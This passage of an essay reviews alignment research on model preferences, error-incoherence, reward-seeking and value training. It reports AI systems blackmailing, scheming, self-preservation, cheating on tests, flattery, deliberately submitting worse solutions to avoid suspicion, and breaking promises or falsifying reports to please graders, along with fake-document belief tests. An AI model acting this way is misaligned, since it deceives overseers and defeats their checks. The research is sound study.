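where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the value is about 0.71, and the model should pick x about 76 percent of the time. If one set of scores also predicts answers that the researchers left out of the fit, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

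The scores predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time, so a trader would find it hard to profit by leading them through a circle of trades. The rankings predicted answers less well when models could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option in a little over 60 percent of cases.

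Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long software logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. But in close cases, the order of the options mattered. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. The researchers interpreted this as indifference, since the models couldn't answer "neither", and found that counting such cases as fifty-fifty improved the fit.

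That is plausible, but a model with no view about a pair might do the same. Adding a dollar to one option could distinguish indifference from having no view, because someone who is exactly indifferent should then choose that option, while someone who has never formed a view might not.

A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) told models in the prompt that users wanted one thing and an automated grader would reward another. In one published transcript, the model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the question as a test and gave the users' preferred answer. A preference that stays the same after translation into Korean may therefore still depend on the answer the model expects the questioner to want.

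Even consistent answers reveal little about where they came from. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a self-described toy project, had a model with about two billion parameters mark each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and training reinforced the answers with higher marks. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One run produced a Party loyalist, another produced a model that professed love for the universe, and a third produced one that kept announcing that its draft deserved full marks. The resulting models were largely self-consistent. Training can therefore produce a consistent character that it never specified, at least in a small model talking about itself.

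### Consistent and erratic mistakes

A person can know exactly which house he wants to live in and still get lost driving there. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the driving. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal would fail in the same way each time, while a muddled one would fail differently on each attempt. They separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

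error = bias² + variance.

Suppose two Pebblesorter apprentices have to build heaps of 13 pebbles. One always builds heaps of 16, and the other alternates between 10 and 16. Both are off by three pebbles every time, so both have an average squared error of 9. The first apprentice's error is all bias because every heap is too big by the same amount, while the second's is all variance because the heaps average the correct 13. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first apprentice and 1 for the second.

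The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain some of this. But when the researchers split each question's answers at the median length, the longer answers varied more, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

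Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less erratic on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

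Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. On this view, Biko's machine would be more likely to knock over its heaps than to build a million of them. Such accidents could still hurt people, but the stories would be a poor guide to the main danger.

The evidence for that forecast is limited, partly because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, of which 50 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. The share rises from 50 to 80 percent even though variance falls. Random errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of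 answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging would not correct a wrong goal, and they point out that it doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo.

The study's tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers believed that training had aimed the models at more or less the right thing. They warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, this part of the bias could dominate as more capable models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about that case, so the study is only weak evidence against their view.

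### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Consistency has no bearing on whether a model's values are human. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are not, and the online supplement to their book lists six kinds of behaviour as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues quote the list:

1. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves) and left itself messages.
2. Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
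3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
4. Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are what one would expect from alien drives and contradict the theory that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is "distinctly human, not alien", and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. They also argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, the two should accept superintelligent AI if it is morally similar to us.

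The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the list as evidence of alien motives, because a model that had learned human vices from human writing would fail in these ways too. The list still counts against the idea that niceness comes easily. The reply is less reassuring as an answer to the fear of superintelligence. Most people wouldn't want a blackmailer to have absolute power, however human his reasons, and the Superhappies were dangerous to humanity because of concerns they shared with humans.

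An act that looks human can also have an unfamiliar motive, as Klurl argued about children who obey their parents. A person who flatters usually wants to be liked or to get a favour. A model might flatter because it has picked up a similar wish for the user's approval, because it expects a high score, or out of habit, with no further aim. All three motives produce the same behaviour as long as users enjoy praise and graders reward it. Researchers could tell them apart by testing cases where the user dislikes praise but the model believes its grader rewards it, and cases where the reverse is true.

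| The model's motive | User enjoys praise, grader penalizes it | User dislikes praise, grader rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | Flatters | Stops |
| A high score | Stops | Flatters |
| Habit | Flatters | Flatters |

A model that aims for a high score still isn't obviously alien, since plenty of students write whatever the examiner likes. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A student who copied homework might do the same. But students generally want marks to get a degree or a job, or to please their parents. A mind that wanted the marks for their own sake, even after the school had closed and nobody would read them, would be much closer to a Pebblesorter.

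The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues collected suggest that many of the models' preferences come from human writing. Larger models' rankings resembled one another more, even across companies, and the researchers suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. Yet few people would endorse everything in those rankings. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. Probably nobody had written down that trade-off between lives for the model to copy, so models can evidently develop preferences from human writing that hardly any of the writers held.

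### What the grader wants

Reward-seeking, a model's tendency to aim at what it thinks its grader will score highly, is the best candidate so far for a coherent value that no human author supplied. People have written a great deal about pleasing examiners, but developers don't try to make a model care about its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains why training might do so anyway. Seeking reward is a single goal that fits every task, so training has many chances to reinforce it. A schemer, which seeks reward only to protect some longer-term aim, also has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves that aim. This extra reasoning doesn't help the model score higher in training, so it might disappear.

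Other motives would do about as well in training. A model's goal might be reinforcement for each separate action, or release by its developers even if that meant a lower score. It might also have several narrower motives that together earn a high score. The label "reward-seeker" may therefore cover several different values that would lead to different behavior only later.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test for reward-seeking without asking the model anything. They altered what it believed:

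1. They wrote about 4,600 fake documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, on what the grader likes, and about as many on what someone else likes.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention these preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

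If the copies differ in the direction the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither made the code better.

The opposing preferences were necessary because models' inferences had muddled the results of an earlier version of the test. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style. To check the improved test, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

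They then applied the test to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. This run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the snapshots are not the o3 that the public used. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader's taste more. The results changed much less over the run when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against one another. A model that had simply become more suggestible should have changed in both kinds of test.

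A more serious test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

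| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's odds of breaking a promise were higher when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, by a factor of about two early in training and almost 70 late in training. The late snapshot often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning. In one transcript, it wrote that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, concluded that keeping its word would fail the grader's tests, and described its planned action as deception. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

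The late snapshot already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed its behavior little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty had a large effect, and when both snapshots believed this, the late one was more honest than the early one. Developers who tested both under a grader known to reward honesty would have concluded that training had improved the model's character.

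Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or sought it to protect another goal. The same uncertainty applies to Darwin's bee and her brothers. Redwood Research discusses an "honest test" that might help. Developers would give a model real control over its own training inside a sealed system, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward would in theory accept, while a schemer would have reason to decline, because accepting might stop the developers from releasing it. The test works only if the model believes what the developers tell it.

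### Newer models and a failed replication

More recent models show signs of the same tendency, though other developers measured them in other ways. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found traces of attention to a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on whether they were easy to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

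Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency, though the effect varies considerably between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. The average shift towards the grader's taste was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2.

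Reward-seeking may not always grow during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce the effect. But outsiders can't repeat the original experiment because o3's intermediate snapshots are not public. For now, the clearest evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run.

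A theory of when training favours such a trait would help explain the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework against several models and training methods.

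If Redwood Research's reasoning is right, the variety of the training tasks could be one such pressure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training rewards 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one kind of task, training can reinforce a trick that works only on that task 1,000 times, and can reinforce aiming at the grader just as often. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce each such trick only ten times, but it can still reinforce aiming at the grader 1,000 times.

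This complicates the obvious remedy for mistakes like the one in CoinRun, which is to vary the tasks. More varied training removes narrow errors, but it may do so by strengthening a broad motive, which could be the wrong one, such as seeking reward. A sincere wish to help would also have 1,000 chances to be strengthened. The two motives earn different rewards only when the grader makes a mistake, and then reward-seeking earns more. So how often graders make mistakes may matter more than how varied the tasks are.

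### Whether good values last

Developers can also try to strengthen values they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI, added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model in these conversations for traits such as honesty, fairness, concern for human welfare and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, which covered areas such as deception, flattery, cheating and medical advice.

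The improvement spread to subjects left out of the training. A model trained on these traits only in conversations about health also became less deceptive elsewhere, and one trained on them without any health or science examples gave better answers about health. The trained model was harder to corrupt with prompts to play a harmful character, but it followed helpful instructions as well as before. It was also more resistant to corruption when the researchers deliberately trained it on bad medical advice. However, the model it was compared with in that test had undergone no reinforcement learning, so the researchers could not say how much of the resistance came from the good traits.

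These results are the best evidence that a developer can get roughly the values it trains for, and they count against the view that such training inevitably produces unrelated values. Training in one kind of good conduct also seems to have strengthened others, much as the Babyeaters' sense of honour grew out of older feelings, though the models had a better starting point.

Developers can replace a model's values as well as strengthen them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed, much as Biko's machine would have done. But the researchers cautioned that this didn't show any model resisting such a change. When they trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent.

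Reward-seeking makes OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. A model could do well on the 53 tests because it has learned either to value honesty or to recognize when a grader wants it. The spread from health to other subjects fits both explanations, because graders in many subjects want honest answers. Resistance to harmful prompts is somewhat better evidence for the first, but a reward-seeker might also guess that a request to play a villain is a test. Højmark's method could separate the two explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of the OpenAI model that graders now reward finishing the task at any cost and another that they reward honesty, then check whether the first copy still keeps its promise to the supervisor.
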